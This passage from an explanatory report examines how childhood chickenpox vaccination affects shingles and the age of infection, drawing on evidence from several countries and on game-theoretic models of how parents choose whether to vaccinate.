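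*The Impact of Universal Varicella Vaccination on Herpes Zoster Incidence* (Leung, Dooling and colleagues, 2022) examined insurance claims from 1998 to 2019. Among people aged 30 and over, all born before the vaccine, shingles increased at first, but the increase slowed from 2007, beginning with people over 60. Among younger people, the rate fell in each age group once everyone in it had been born after the vaccine arrived. The journal version found similar patterns among adults when it measured shingles visits as a share of all emergency visits, so a greater readiness to see a doctor is unlikely to explain these patterns.

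Leung and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the predicted rise in shingles among adults. This is good evidence against a large, early increase like the one in Brisson's model, but weaker evidence against a small or late one. Under progressive boosting, the Belgian model's peak comes 46 years after vaccination begins, which in the United States would be around 2041. The slowdown in people over 60 also began soon after a shingles vaccine for that age group became available in 2006, and the vaccine could have hidden some of the effect of lost boosting.

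One finding from the American data fits the boosting hypothesis. Wambua and colleagues note that after vaccination began, shingles rose more among adults living with children, who would have lost the most contact with chickenpox, than among adults living without them. Boosting may therefore matter for individuals even though its effect is too small to stand out in national rates.

### Discounting and the time horizon

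Any harm from lost boosting falls on people who already carry the virus when vaccination begins. After they have died, most adults will have been vaccinated as children, and shingles should be rarer than before. Comparing long-run steady states at high coverage, as in earlier sections, would therefore miss most of the harm.

van Hoek, Melegaro and colleagues (2012), in *The cost-effectiveness of varicella and combined varicella and herpes zoster vaccination programmes*, modelled this sequence for the United Kingdom. They warned that health could get worse overall in the first 30 to 50 years. The programmes they judged cost-effective owed that result to benefits 80 to 100 years or more after the start.

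At a discount rate of 3%, a QALY lost in year 20 counts for nearly six times as much as one gained in year 80. At 1.5%, the rate in Belgian guidelines for health, it counts for about 2.4 times as much. In Brisson's model, infant vaccination causes a net loss of QALYs when health effects are discounted at 3% or 6%. Without discounting, it produces a net gain, at a cost of about £19,300 per QALY. If the analysis stops after 30 years, there is again a net loss.

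Nash coverage can exceed utilitarian coverage because of the age shift or because of shingles. Discounting weakens the age-shift argument against vaccination, as in the earlier example, but strengthens the shingles argument, because the harm to today's adults comes before most of the benefit to vaccinated generations.

Adding up QALYs also treats a loss to one person as fully offset by an equal gain to another. Wambua and colleagues mention an alternative, contractualism, which holds that a policy must be justifiable to each person it affects, whatever the total. They suggest that contractualism could favour protecting children from chickenpox even if shingles increased among the elderly, and the exact size of the boosting effect would then matter much less.

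### Vaccinating older adults against shingles

A shingles vaccine can replace some of the protection that adults lose. Walker, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of herpes zoster vaccination in an older United Kingdom population*, found that the older, live vaccine prevented 64% of shingles cases and 81% of cases of postherpetic neuralgia. If half of older adults took this vaccine, about a third of shingles cases in that age group would be prevented, including a third of any extra cases from lost boosting. The external harm of each chickenpox vaccination would shrink by the same proportion, so vaccinating children would be worthwhile up to a higher chickenpox vaccine cost.

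The shingles vaccine removes the harm in only some models. In Belgium, offering a newer vaccine at age 60 prevents any rise in shingles under temporary boosting. Under progressive boosting, it cuts the peak increase from 78.7% to 39.6%. In the Thai model, the shingles vaccine protects for five years. If half or more of children have the chickenpox vaccine, at least 80% of adults would have to take the shingles vaccine to avoid a rise in shingles. The highest national coverage that Bakker and colleagues cite is 50%.

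## What happened where the chickenpox vaccine was used

The models predict that high coverage makes chickenpox rarer at every age, but that more adults may catch it if coverage stays in the middle range for decades. The United States and Israel offer the vaccine to all children, which usually leads to high coverage. Many parents in China, and in Japan until 2014, had to decide for themselves whether to buy the vaccine, and coverage stayed much lower.

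### The United States since 1995

The United States began recommending one dose of the chickenpox vaccine for all toddlers in 1995 and added a second, at ages four to six, in 2007. *The impact of varicella vaccination on varicella-related hospitalization rates* gives coverage of 43% for 1998, 59% for 1999 and 76% for 2001. Since 2007, at least 90% of toddlers have had a first dose.

Marin, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *25 Years of Varicella Vaccination Program in the United States*, compared the years before the vaccine with 2019. Among people under 50, the yearly rate of chickenpox fell by more than 97%, hospital admissions by 94% and deaths by 97%. They left out older people because doctors sometimes record shingles as chickenpox.

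The next table shows average yearly hospital admissions. The figures come from Marin (2023), *25 Years of Varicella Vaccination Program in the United States*, a presentation to the government's vaccine advisers. Those for the two older groups were calculated by subtraction.

| Age | Admissions per year, 1993–95 | Admissions per year, 2018–19 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 1,338 | 55 | −96% |
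| 1–4 | 4,309 | 80 | −98% |
| 5–19 | 2,927 | 150 | −95% |
| 20–49 | 2,999 | 498 | −83% |

In the United States, adults have made up a larger share of chickenpox cases since the vaccine was introduced, but the number of adult cases has not risen. Adults' share of hospital admissions for chickenpox among people under 50 rose from 26% before the vaccine to 64% afterwards, while the number of adults admitted fell by five sixths. Chickenpox deaths at ages 20 to 49 fell by 94%. The overall rate of chickenpox, which includes less severe cases, also fell in every age group between 2005–06 and 2018–19.

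Infants under one are too young for the vaccine, so their hospital admissions fell almost entirely because other people were vaccinated. *Live Attenuated Varicella Vaccine* reports that cases in this age group fell by 90% between 1995 and 2008. Models that start at age one leave out this external benefit.

Coverage was in the middle range only around the turn of the century. *The incidence of varicella and herpes zoster in Massachusetts*, a survey from those years, found that chickenpox became 79% less common in the whole population between 1998 and 2003, but only 27% less common among adults. Only 34 of about 8,200 adults in the 1998 survey reported having had it, too few to be sure that adult cases fell. Still, the survey shows no sign of a rise in adult cases while coverage was in the range where the age shift should do the most harm.

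This is a weaker test of the theory than it seems. Most American adults at the time had had chickenpox as children and, as with rubella, any harm from the age shift would take years to appear. Even in 2019, the oldest people born since the programme began were only about 24, and by then the virus was so rare that susceptible adults were seldom exposed to it.

### Breakthrough infections and the second dose

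One dose greatly reduced chickenpox but did not stop it from spreading in schools. *Varicella-zoster virus post-exposure management and prophylaxis* reports that a single dose is about 85% effective. This left enough children susceptible for outbreaks to occur even where nearly everyone had been vaccinated.

The second dose closed much of this gap. Reported cases fell from 25.4 per 100,000 people in 2005–06 to 3.9 in 2013–14. Outbreaks also became smaller over the whole programme, with the proportion involving fewer than ten cases rising from 28% to 73%.

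The Public Health Agency of Sweden's *Evaluation of an introduction of vaccination against varicella* (2024) describes a study in northern California that followed 7,585 vaccinated children from 1995 to 2009 by telephoning their parents. The rate of breakthrough infections fell from about 26 per 1,000 children per year in the first four years after vaccination to 2 by 2009. About a third of the children later had a second dose, and none of them caught chickenpox after it. This decline in breakthrough infections is the opposite of what Liu and colleagues suggested from their model for the USA and Israel, in which wider coverage could make such infections more common.

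The fall doesn't prove that protection lasts, because the children were exposed to the virus less often as vaccination spread, which could have hidden some waning. Other studies in the Swedish evaluation compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children, and their results differ. In Navarra, Spain, the effectiveness of one dose fell from 93% in the first year to 61% after the third. In schools in West Virginia, it fell more slowly, from 93% in the first five years to 82% after ten. A German study of 1.4 million children found no link between effectiveness and time since vaccination.

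The external effect depends on how often vaccinated people fall ill as coverage rises, whatever the reason. In California, they fell ill less often as it rose. Even if contact with the virus renews immunity, any harm to vaccinated people would have come at intermediate coverage, which the United States passed within a few years.

### Whether the American programme paid for itself

In *Health and economic impact of the United States varicella vaccination program, 1996–2020*, Zhou, Leung and colleagues estimated that vaccination prevented 91 million cases, 238,000 hospital admissions and almost 2,000 deaths over 25 years. The programme cost $33.5 billion and avoided $56.9 billion in illness costs, a net saving of $23.4 billion. Under the least favourable assumptions they tried, the saving was still $9.2 billion.

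As in the Taiwanese study, the programme saves money only if lost work is counted. Lost work and lost earnings from early deaths made up $41.4 billion of the costs avoided. The other $15.5 billion, mainly medical care, was less than half of what the programme cost. The estimate covers only people under 50 and leaves out shingles.

The study's prices also help show where the United States falls within the ranges of vaccine cost in the earlier calculations. In 2020, two doses cost about $330 to $385, including the visits, lost work and side effects. A child's case of chickenpox cost $396 in parents' lost work alone. The vaccine cost, c, was therefore slightly below the cost of one childhood case, and the difference is larger when the cost of treating the case is included.

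An adult who caught chickenpox lost work worth $1,476, which gives a severity ratio of about 3.7. In the two-dose calculation, Nash coverage could exceed utilitarian coverage only if the vaccine cost, c, was above 1.86 with a severity ratio of 10, or above 1.13 with a ratio of 3. American prices are below both limits. On these figures, free riding should leave voluntary coverage in the United States slightly below the utilitarian level.

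American coverage does not directly test that prediction, because vaccination there is not fully voluntary. Starting in 1999, national guidelines recommended that states require the vaccine for childcare and school. A requirement makes declining harder, since parents must obtain an exemption or keep their child out of school. Most doses were also bought with public money, so many families did not pay the full price.

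### Israel and other national programmes

Israel added two doses of chickenpox vaccine to its national programme in 2008. *Impact of Universal Varicella Vaccination in Israel* (Fallach, Lasalvia and colleagues, 2025) compares 2003–2007 with 2010–2020, using the records of Maccabi Healthcare Services, a large health insurer and provider.

| Group | Yearly cases per 100,000, 2003–2007 | Yearly cases per 100,000, 2010–2020 | Estimated reduction due to the programme |
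|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 1–7 | 5,710 | 1,063 | 82% |
| All ages | 1,270 | 410 | 67% |

The estimates in the last column come from a time-series model, which uses the trend and seasonal pattern before the programme to project what would have happened without it. They are fairly uncertain, with a 95% prediction interval of 48% to 76% for all ages.

The rate of cases almost certainly fell outside the target group of children aged 1 to 7 too. It could have risen only if those children made up more than 18% of the insurer's members, assuming their share stayed constant. But everyone else includes infants, older children and adults, so their overall rate could have fallen even if the rate among adults rose.

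Medical costs fell by 82% among children aged 1 to 7, as did cases. Across all ages, costs fell by only 51%, considerably less than cases did. The remaining patients may have been older and more expensive to treat, as expected from the age shift, although prices and medical practice could also have changed.

The shift toward older patients was much clearer in Sicily, which began offering one dose to all children in 2003 and a second in 2010. According to the Swedish evaluation, reported cases fell from 5,290 in 2003 to 207 in 2012, while the median age of patients in hospital rose from 5 to 20. The number of adult cases did not necessarily rise. If adults had 7% of cases in 2003, as in the United States before the vaccine, that would be about 370 cases, more than the total for all ages in 2012.

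In Taiwan, which began vaccinating nationwide in 2004, chickenpox shifted only slightly toward older children. *Epidemiological characteristics of varicella from 2000 to 2008* found that chickenpox had been most common at ages 4 and 5, with 66 cases per 1,000 children a year. By 2008 the peak was at age 6, with 23 per 1,000. Among children over 7, the rate hardly changed.

Costa Rica, which uses a single dose, is the exception. *Persistent Varicella Transmission in a High-Coverage Single-Dose Vaccination Program* compares chickenpox hospital admissions there in 2015–2018 and 2021–2024. Admissions of children under five fell from 53 to 23, while admissions of adults aged 20 to 44 rose from 37 to 50. The later period includes part of the COVID-19 pandemic, when chickenpox admissions were unusually low, so the pandemic is unlikely to explain the rise.

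The numbers are small, and both periods come after vaccination began, so they don't show whether adults are worse off than they would be without the vaccine. But they fit what the models predict for a single dose, which lets the virus keep circulating among people who had neither the vaccine nor the disease as children.

### Japan before and after 2014

Takahashi developed the chickenpox vaccine in Japan, where it went on sale in 1987 but was not included in the routine programme until 2014. Until then, parents who wanted it had to seek it out. *Reconstructing the transmission dynamics of varicella in Japan* (Suzuki and Nishiura, 2022) gives two figures for coverage in the 1990s: about 20%, based on vaccine sales, and about 40%, from an earlier paper.

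Coverage began to rise around 2010, when some local governments started to subsidise the vaccine. The Japan Pediatric Society recommended two doses in 2012, and in 2014 the national programme began to offer them to children aged one and two. Coverage had reached 90% by 2017. Reported cases fell by 76% between 2011 and 2019.

Among children aged 10 to 14, however, cases rose every year after 2014. Suzuki and Nishiura used a model to estimate how many children of each age were still susceptible and how likely they were to be infected. The risk to susceptible children was highest at age four until 2013, but by 2018–19 it was highest at ages 10 to 14.

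Many of the older children were born shortly before the programme began, so they were too old for the routine vaccine, and they had not caught the virus before vaccination of younger children made it rarer. Suzuki and Nishiura expect this unusually susceptible group to remain noticeable until around 2027. They suggest that the virus also spread more among teenagers, perhaps at school, which would explain why teenagers' risk rose while younger children's fell.

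Unlike the age shift in the steady-state models, which comes from coverage that stays too low, this one came from a rapid move to high coverage. It should pass as vaccinated children replace the older, unvaccinated ones. A catch-up campaign might have prevented it. Finland offered the vaccine to all susceptible children under 12 when its programme began, and had fewer than 1,000 confirmed cases within three years.

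Japan's long period of low coverage would be more informative about voluntary vaccination, but its case figures come from about 3,000 paediatric clinics and hospitals, which seldom see adults. The figures therefore cannot show whether chickenpox became more common among adults.

### China

China has used its own chickenpox vaccine since 2000 but has not added it to the national programme, and many parents have paid for it. *Epidemiological characteristics of breakthrough varicella cases among students in Jiulongpo District, Chongqing* (Zhou, Long and Xie, 2025) cites a survey showing that in 2020, 53% of children aged 1 to 14 had received one dose and only 11% had received two.

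Their own study covers 3,559 chickenpox cases among kindergarten and school pupils between 2019 and 2023. Breakthrough infections made up 27% of the cases. The share was 37% in kindergartens and 7% in high schools, perhaps because fewer of the older students had been vaccinated.

The share of cases that are breakthrough infections depends on coverage as well as effectiveness, so a large share doesn't necessarily mean the vaccine is failing. If everyone were vaccinated, every case would be a breakthrough infection. If about two thirds of students had received a single dose that prevents 81% of cases, 27% of cases would be breakthrough infections. Zhou and colleagues recommend moving to two doses. Earlier research they cite found 8.5 breakthrough infections per 1,000 people per year after one dose and 2.2 after two.

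They also warn that if coverage stays between 30% and 70% for a long time, both cases and deaths will rise because people are infected at older ages. In the simple model, by contrast, total infections always fall as coverage rises, though deaths could still increase if more adults are infected. In mainland China, schoolchildren still had 83% of reported cases in 2016–2019, so chickenpox had not become mainly an adult disease there.

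### How close voluntary coverage comes to Nash coverage

Coverage in Japan and China was well below the level in most national programmes, as would be expected if families were free riding. But the simplest Nash models do not predict coverage of 20% or 50%. In the illustrative single-dose calculation, where all families face the same costs, stable coverage was either zero or 100%.

Coverage can be stable at an intermediate level when families differ. If a fifth of parents find the vaccine cheap or greatly fear chickenpox, and the rest are far from persuaded, coverage will settle at about 20%. The Japanese figures are therefore compatible with Nash coverage, but they give the theory little support because almost any coverage would fit some mixture of families. To test the prediction, researchers would need to measure families' costs and beliefs separately, use them to predict coverage, and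 compare the result with actual coverage.

Japan's coverage rose alongside subsidies, a recommendation from paediatricians and finally a place in the routine schedule, and the effects of these would also have to be separated from self-interest. A free or subsidised vaccine lowers the price, a routine appointment saves parents the effort of arranging one, and official advice may change what they believe about the disease. All three fit into the vaccine cost or the perceived infection cost, but the national figures cannot show how much each contributed.

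Doctors and manufacturers also affect coverage. Parents cannot buy a vaccine that local clinics do not stock, and they may never consider one that their doctor does not mention. Low coverage for these reasons is not free riding, because the parents have not weighed the vaccine and turned it down.

Local rules, however, can increase the private benefit of vaccination. In Chongqing, students with chickenpox must stay at home for 14 days, and health workers monitor their classmates for 21 days. These rules are meant to control outbreaks, but they also make an infection more burdensome for a family.

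### How governments have weighed the age shift

The Swedish evaluation cites WHO advice that coverage below 80% is likely to shift chickenpox to older ages and raise the risk of complications among those who catch it. In 2024, WHO's expert advisers recommended dropping a similar requirement for rubella, but the case for a minimum is stronger for chickenpox because it is more contagious. In the simple model with an R0 of 12 (the top of the range for England and Wales), 80% is also the coverage at which adult infections return to their pre-vaccine level.

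If the vaccine is cheap enough to be worthwhile, utilitarian coverage is higher than this kind of minimum, because total cost keeps falling as coverage rises from 80% to the elimination threshold.

Sweden's public health agency completed its evaluation in October 2024. At the time, almost all Swedish children caught chickenpox by the age of 12, and about 300 people a year went to hospital with it. The agency's model predicted that two doses would reduce cases from more than 100,000 a year to a few hundred within seven or eight years. It also predicted a temporary rebound after about five years, possibly because many children would reach school age still susceptible.

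The agency's response to the age shift was a catch-up campaign for susceptible children up to age 18. In the model, the campaign removed the rebound and brought cases below 1,000 a year within three years. It also raised the health gain over 95 years from about 11,300 to 12,400 QALYs.

With or without the campaign, vaccination saved society money, mainly because parents would miss less work. For the health system alone, each QALY cost slightly more than 200,000 kronor (about €17,000). But every scenario assumed 95% coverage for both the routine programme and the campaign, so the results are of little use for predicting what would happen if many parents declined. The agency found that most Swedish parents intended to accept the vaccine if it became part of the national programme.

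The United Kingdom long declined to vaccinate all children. Models such as Brisson and Edmunds' had predicted that a programme could do net harm, mostly by increasing shingles. By the time the UK's vaccine advisers recommended a programme in November 2023, American data had shown no large rise in shingles traceable to the vaccine, and some newer models were more favourable to vaccination. England began routine vaccination in 2026.

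The British advisers chose the vaccine that combines chickenpox with measles, mumps and rubella, even for the first dose. They judged that its small extra risk of fever-related seizures mattered less than sparing children an injection. *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the US advisory panel voted instead for separate vaccines in September 2025. Both choices affect the vaccine cost as families see it, because a combined vaccine saves an injection and a separate one may reassure parents who worry about seizures.

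### American policy and coverage in 2026

The US recommendation of two doses for all children still stands, although the system behind it is in dispute. In January 2026 the federal government issued a new childhood schedule that weakened several recommendations. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026) does not list chickenpox among the changes. In March a federal court suspended that schedule, the appointments of 13 members of the advisory panel, and their earlier votes. Raymond's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that an appeals court heard the government's challenge on 6 October.

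Changes to school requirements could affect chickenpox more. In August, President Trump signed an order that presses states to relax them, according to *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026). KFF expects no immediate or sweeping effect, partly because states increasingly set their own policies (*The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*, 2026). Without a requirement, the only downside for parents who declined the vaccine would be the risk of infection, and coverage would move closer to true Nash coverage.

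Coverage is falling slowly for now. MLO's *CDC publishes U.S. kindergarten vaccination trends* reports that 92.2% of children who started kindergarten in 2025–26 had received two doses of chickenpox vaccine. CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* shows that coverage fell from the previous year in more than half of the states. The share of kindergartners exempt from one or more vaccines rose from 3.6% to 4.2%, according to Axios' *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* (2026).

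### Why no country has reached equilibrium

The models compare populations in which vaccination coverage has stayed the same for decades, and no such comparison is available for chickenpox in any country. Coverage in the United States passed through the middle range too quickly. Japan had low coverage for a long time, but there is no good record of adult cases from that period. In China, coverage has changed too recently for most vaccinated children to have reached middle age.

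Too little time has also passed to judge how long the vaccine's protection lasts. The first American children to receive a routine second dose, at ages four to six in 2007, were in their mid-twenties in 2026. If their protection fades at 40, breakthrough infections could become more common and more severe well after the period the 25-year reviews cover.

*Influence of demographic changes on the impact of vaccination against varicella*, a modelling study for Germany, predicted this kind of reversal. Cases would fall by up to 90% within about ten years of the start of vaccination, then rise to a third of the level expected without a vaccine, mainly through breakthrough infections. Cases among people over nine and deaths would both exceed the levels expected without a vaccine, though deaths would average fewer than ten a year. In the United States, cases were still falling 24 years after vaccination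 began, which is evidence against such an early rebound, at least with two doses.

National records are also not enough to determine utilitarian coverage. They support the conclusion that about 90% coverage is far better for Americans than none, but each country has only one coverage history, so its total costs at a sustained 50% or 70% remain unknown. If exemptions keep rising, coverage in some American states might eventually fall to such levels, but the full effect on adult cases would take many years to appear.

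## Whether parents choose as the Nash model assumes

The simplest Nash prediction assumes that parents know the risk of infection at current coverage, consider only their own family and face similar costs. Parents often depart from all three, although people do free ride to some extent when they play vaccination games for money.

### What parents know about chickenpox

*Negative attitude and low intention to vaccinate universally against varicella* (van Lier, Tostmann and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2012 survey of 491 parents in the Netherlands, where almost no children had the chickenpox vaccine at the time. Only 30% knew that about 95% of Dutch people have had the disease by the age of 12, and the rest guessed too low. However, 62% overestimated how many people are hospitalised with it each year. The first error lowers the expected harm from infection and the second raises it, so they may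 partly cancel out.

Still, only 20% of these parents thought chickenpox serious enough to vaccinate against, and 65% thought it was better to have had it. If the national programme offered the vaccine free, 28% would probably or definitely accept it, compared with 20% if they had to pay.

In Sweden, Arnheim-Dahlström, Zarabi and colleagues (2021), in *Parental acceptance and knowledge of varicella vaccination in relation to socioeconomics*, found that 35% of 2,212 parents had not heard of the vaccine. Among those who did not intend to vaccinate, 49% said this was because the vaccine was not in the national programme, and only 25% said it was because the disease is mild. If the programme included it, 85% of all parents would be very likely to accept. (Some of the authors worked for MSD, which makes a chickenpox vaccine.)

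Because official advice can change parents' beliefs, a survey taken before a programme starts may be a poor guide to coverage afterwards.

### Free riding in the laboratory

In a laboratory game, researchers can tell players the exact risks, which makes it easier to see how players respond to incentives. In *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions*, Ibuka, Li and colleagues (2014) had 269 students play 24 rounds in groups of eight to ten. Vaccination cost points, infection usually cost more, and the students' pay depended on their final score. After each round, they learned how many others had vaccinated.

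A player's probability of vaccinating fell by 19 percentage points as the share of others who had vaccinated in the previous round rose from zero to 100%. This is free riding, but weaker than pure self-interest would produce. In the low-risk rounds, an unvaccinated player's chance of infection fell from 80% to zero as coverage rose from zero to 50%, so a player who cared only about points would not vaccinate at high coverage. Players were also more likely to vaccinate after catching the infection, even though each round was independent of the last.

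Lim and Zhang (2020), in *Herd immunity and a vaccination game*, tested the Bauch–Earn infection formula on 384 students in groups of eight. They described vaccination as buying a shield against turning red, to keep opinions about real vaccines from affecting the game. They concluded that voluntary vaccination can achieve herd immunity, which seems to contradict the earlier result that coverage always stays below the elimination threshold when people act in their own interest.

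The difference comes from the size of the groups. In one version of the game, R0 is 2, so four of the eight players must vaccinate to reach the threshold, and an infection costs eight times as much as a vaccination. At the Nash equilibrium, each player vaccinates with a probability of 52%, and by chance at least four do so in 68% of rounds. In a large population with the same costs, the standard formula gives a Nash coverage of 43%, which is below the 50% threshold, and coverage would vary little by chance. A group of eight can therefore reach herd immunity even when free riding would keep a city from reaching it.

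Lim and Zhang's players did not follow the theory exactly. Some vaccinated even in a version where the vaccine cost more than it was worth and the predicted coverage was zero.

Other games make infection worse for some players than for others. In *Using Game Theory to Examine Incentives in Influenza Vaccination Behavior*, Chapman and colleagues (2012) assigned students to play as young or elderly people. As with real influenza, the elderly players lost more if they fell ill, but the young players did more to spread the infection. The researchers paid players according to their own scores in half of the groups and according to the group's total in the other half.

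With individual pay, more elderly than young players vaccinated, as the Nash equilibrium predicts. With group pay, more young players vaccinated, and total scores were higher. The players therefore knew how to protect the group but mostly did so only when it paid them. In the utilitarian solution, every young player and no elderly player would vaccinate. The players' choices were less extreme than the theory predicted, according to Rutgers University, where Chapman worked.

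*Heterogeneous vulnerability and vaccination behavior* (2025) likewise reports higher uptake among more vulnerable players, in line with the Nash equilibrium. But some players vaccinated every time, whatever the others did. Coverage can't fall below the share of people who behave this way, and a model of identical, calculating families leaves them out.

### When high coverage encourages people

Outside the laboratory, people often find a vaccine more attractive when many others have had it. In *No Such Thing as a Free-Rider?*, Verelst, Kessels and colleagues (2021) asked 4,802 people in the United Kingdom, France and Belgium to choose between hypothetical vaccines. They differed in effectiveness, side effects, ease of access, the burden of the disease, and coverage both nationally and among friends and family. Higher coverage made people more likely to choose a vaccine, especially when choosing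 for a child.

Verelst and colleagues concluded that social norms outweigh free riding. But their design may understate free riding, because they described the burden of the disease separately from coverage. Respondents had to work out for themselves that high coverage would lower their risk, whereas Ibuka and colleagues' players had a table showing it.

High coverage can also make people want to do their share by vaccinating. *Vaccination as a social contract* points out that this motive raises the intention to vaccinate while free riding lowers it, so a person's intention at a given coverage is not enough to measure either. For the same reason, *Bandwagoning, free‐riding and heterogeneity in influenza vaccine decisions* (Galizzi, Lau and colleagues, 2022) describes the effect of publicising high coverage as ambiguous.

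### A cooperative rule for choosing

Parents might also cooperate without caring about other people's children. *Nash versus Kant* (De Donder, Llavador and colleagues, 2024) compares Nash choice with a rule based on Kant's principle that people should act only as they would want everyone to act. A Kantian parent raises or lowers her probability of vaccinating only if her own child would benefit from all families changing theirs in the same proportion, whereas a Nash parent takes other families' choices as given.

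If all families are alike and vaccination always helps others, this rule leads to utilitarian coverage. In the earlier example with R0 = 8 and a vaccine that costs half as much as an infection, Kantian parents would reach 87.5% coverage and Nash parents 75%. (Zero coverage also satisfies the rule as De Donder and colleagues define it, because scaling zero up still gives zero.)

De Donder and colleagues surveyed between 1,052 and 1,210 adults in each of six countries (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Mexico) to see which rule fits better. Respondents estimated the chance of side effects from measles vaccination and the chance that measles would kill or severely disable a child. They also chose between a bad side effect and various risks of their child's death, which showed how bad they thought the side effect was. The researchers used the answers to calculate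 how likely each respondent was to vaccinate under each rule, then compared this with what respondents said they had done.

Neither model fits perfectly, so the comparison includes a "tremble", the probability that a parent does the opposite of what the model predicts. A smaller tremble means a better fit. The tremble was smaller under the Kantian model in all six countries, and the difference was statistically significant in each. But the trembles were large under both models, mostly between 5% and 30%.

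The Kantian model fits better because it always predicts higher coverage than the Nash model, and actual coverage was high. Any other reason to vaccinate would also improve the Nash model's fit. Both models already include one, a small bonus for doing what doctors and society recommend. At actual American coverage, an unvaccinated child's chance of catching measles by age five is about 0.045%, and the typical respondent thought that 0.3% of cases end in death or severe disability. Vaccination therefore reduces a Nash parent's expected loss by about 1.4 millionths of the loss from such an outcome, while the average bonus is worth 3,000 millionths of that loss. A larger bonus would bring Nash coverage closer to actual coverage. The best-fitting bonus differed between the two models, but De Donder and colleagues gave both the same one.

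The answers about side effects are also hard to believe. On average, American respondents put the chance of a side effect at 4.8% and valued life with it at 0.85, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). By the survey's method, a parent with that value would accept a 15% chance of the child's death to avoid the side effect. Many respondents probably misunderstood the question.

In a second survey, 68% of Americans and 58% of French people said that if herd immunity were already well established, this would encourage them to vaccinate their child, while only 6% and 7% said it would discourage them. This is evidence against simple free riding, but it doesn't necessarily support the Kantian rule. Parents may follow others because they want to conform or because they take high coverage as a sign that a vaccine is safe.

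### Vaccinating mainly to protect others

Most vaccines protect both the child and other people, so it is hard to tell which benefit motivates parents. A polio campaign in Israel came close to separating the two motives. In 2013, sewage tests found wild poliovirus in the south of the country. Israeli children had already received an injected vaccine that protected them from paralysis, but the virus could still spread. The health ministry asked parents to give children under ten an additional oral vaccine, mainly to stop transmission. Within weeks, 79% of the children had received it.

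Wells, Huppert and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial polio vaccination in Israel*, combined a survey of parents with a game-theoretic model. They estimated that 38% of the population understood the campaign's purpose and cared about protecting others, and that these people valued others' welfare at 59% of their own. The average across the whole population was 23%. A model that included concern for others was about 17 times as likely as a model of pure self-interest to produce the observed coverage.

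The result is less clear than the situation suggests because only 55% of parents understood that the vaccine was meant to protect others. The campaign promised in its slogan that two drops would protect the family, and about 79% of respondents gave self-interest as their main reason for accepting. Parents who misunderstood the purpose were more likely to vaccinate than those who understood it. The estimated weight also depends on how parents judged the risk of infection, and would be 44% lower if they knew the coverage at which transmission would stop.

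Better information could therefore have reduced coverage. Wells and colleagues calculated that explaining the campaign to more people might lower uptake unless at least 77% of those who understood it cared about others. They estimated the actual share at 70%.

De Donder and colleagues describe a 2012 influenza study by Shim and colleagues with a similar result. People weighed the risk to others about a quarter as heavily as the risk to themselves. When based on people's own beliefs about the disease, the model predicted 27% coverage under pure self-interest, 46% at the social optimum, and 34% with this degree of concern for others, which closed about a third of the gap.

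### When costs and concern for others vary

Amann and Alyousuf (2026) show in *Who Vaccinates When Others Matter?* that concern for others can also lead to too much vaccination. In their model, people differ in how much an infection would harm them, and some also care about the people they regularly meet. The vaccine is perfect, and the risk of infection is proportional to the unvaccinated share of the population.

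Let k be the vaccine cost divided by the expected loss of the most vulnerable person if nobody vaccinates. Let A be the average concern for others, which grows with the share of altruists, the strength of their concern, and the number and vulnerability of their contacts. Then

unvaccinated share = (√(A² + 4k) − A)/2,

while the share that minimizes total cost is √(2k/3). With k = 0.24, utilitarian coverage is 60%. Coverage is 51% if A is zero, 60% if A is 0.2 and 70% if A is 0.5. Beyond 60%, the extra vaccinations cost more than the illness they prevent. Amann and Alyousuf leave the satisfaction people get from helping others out of the total, and including it could change that verdict.

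Coverage can be optimal even if the wrong people vaccinate. Suppose that half the population is self-interested and the other half is altruistic, with an average concern for others of 0.2. Coverage is then exactly 60%, the optimum, but only 40% of the self-interested vaccinate, compared with 80% of the altruists. Some people who would suffer badly from infection are therefore unvaccinated, while others who would hardly be harmed are protected. In the units used for k, the total cost is 0.184 per person, compared with 0.176 at the optimum and 0.181 if everyone were self-interested, so uneven concern for others leaves the population slightly worse off than pure self-interest would.

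*Type Heterogeneity under Private Information* (Amann and Alyousuf, 2026) assumes that everyone is self-interested but that people differ in their costs. If infection is equally bad for everyone and vaccine costs are spread evenly between zero and the expected infection cost when nobody vaccinates, coverage settles at 50%, an intermediate level like those in Japan and China, while the optimum is 67%.

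Parents' beliefs about chickenpox seem to vary widely. *Multifaceted Determinants of Varicella Vaccination Uptake Among Children Aged 1–10 Years* surveyed 996 parents in China. Of these, 53% expected severe symptoms if their child caught chickenpox, and 47% had vaccinated their child. Only 17% of the Swedish parents called chickenpox a severe disease, though the two surveys worded the question differently.

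### Concern for others when severity rises with age

In all these models of cooperation and altruism, one person's vaccination can only help others. But when infection is more severe in adults, vaccination can also harm others by delaying their infections, so a well-informed altruist might have less reason to vaccinate than a selfish parent.

The earlier example with a perfect vaccine, R0 = 8 and a severity ratio of 10 shows when this happens. A parent who weights other people's costs by w compares the vaccine cost with the private benefit plus w times the saving to others. The table uses w = 0.59, the estimate for concerned parents in Israel.

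| Coverage | Benefit counted by a self-interested parent | Benefit counted by a concerned parent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.29 | 1.05 |
| 25% | 2.91 | 1.68 |
| 50% | 3.61 | 2.88 |
| 63% | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| 75% | 3.43 | 4.71 |
| 80% | 2.77 | 5.01 |

Concern for others weakens the case for vaccination when coverage is below 63% and strengthens it above that level. If the vaccine cost is 2, self-interested parents take up a new vaccine until coverage reaches 83.1%. If all parents were well informed and concerned for others, nobody would want to vaccinate first, so altruism could keep coverage at zero, even though the optimum is the elimination threshold of 87.5%. Coverage would climb to that threshold only if something first pushed it past about 33%.

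This trap is unlikely in practice. If at least a third of families considered only themselves, their vaccinations alone would raise coverage enough for concerned parents to join in. A cheap vaccine would also prevent it. If the vaccine cost a third as much as a childhood infection, roughly the ratio in Taiwan, concerned parents would vaccinate even if nobody else did.

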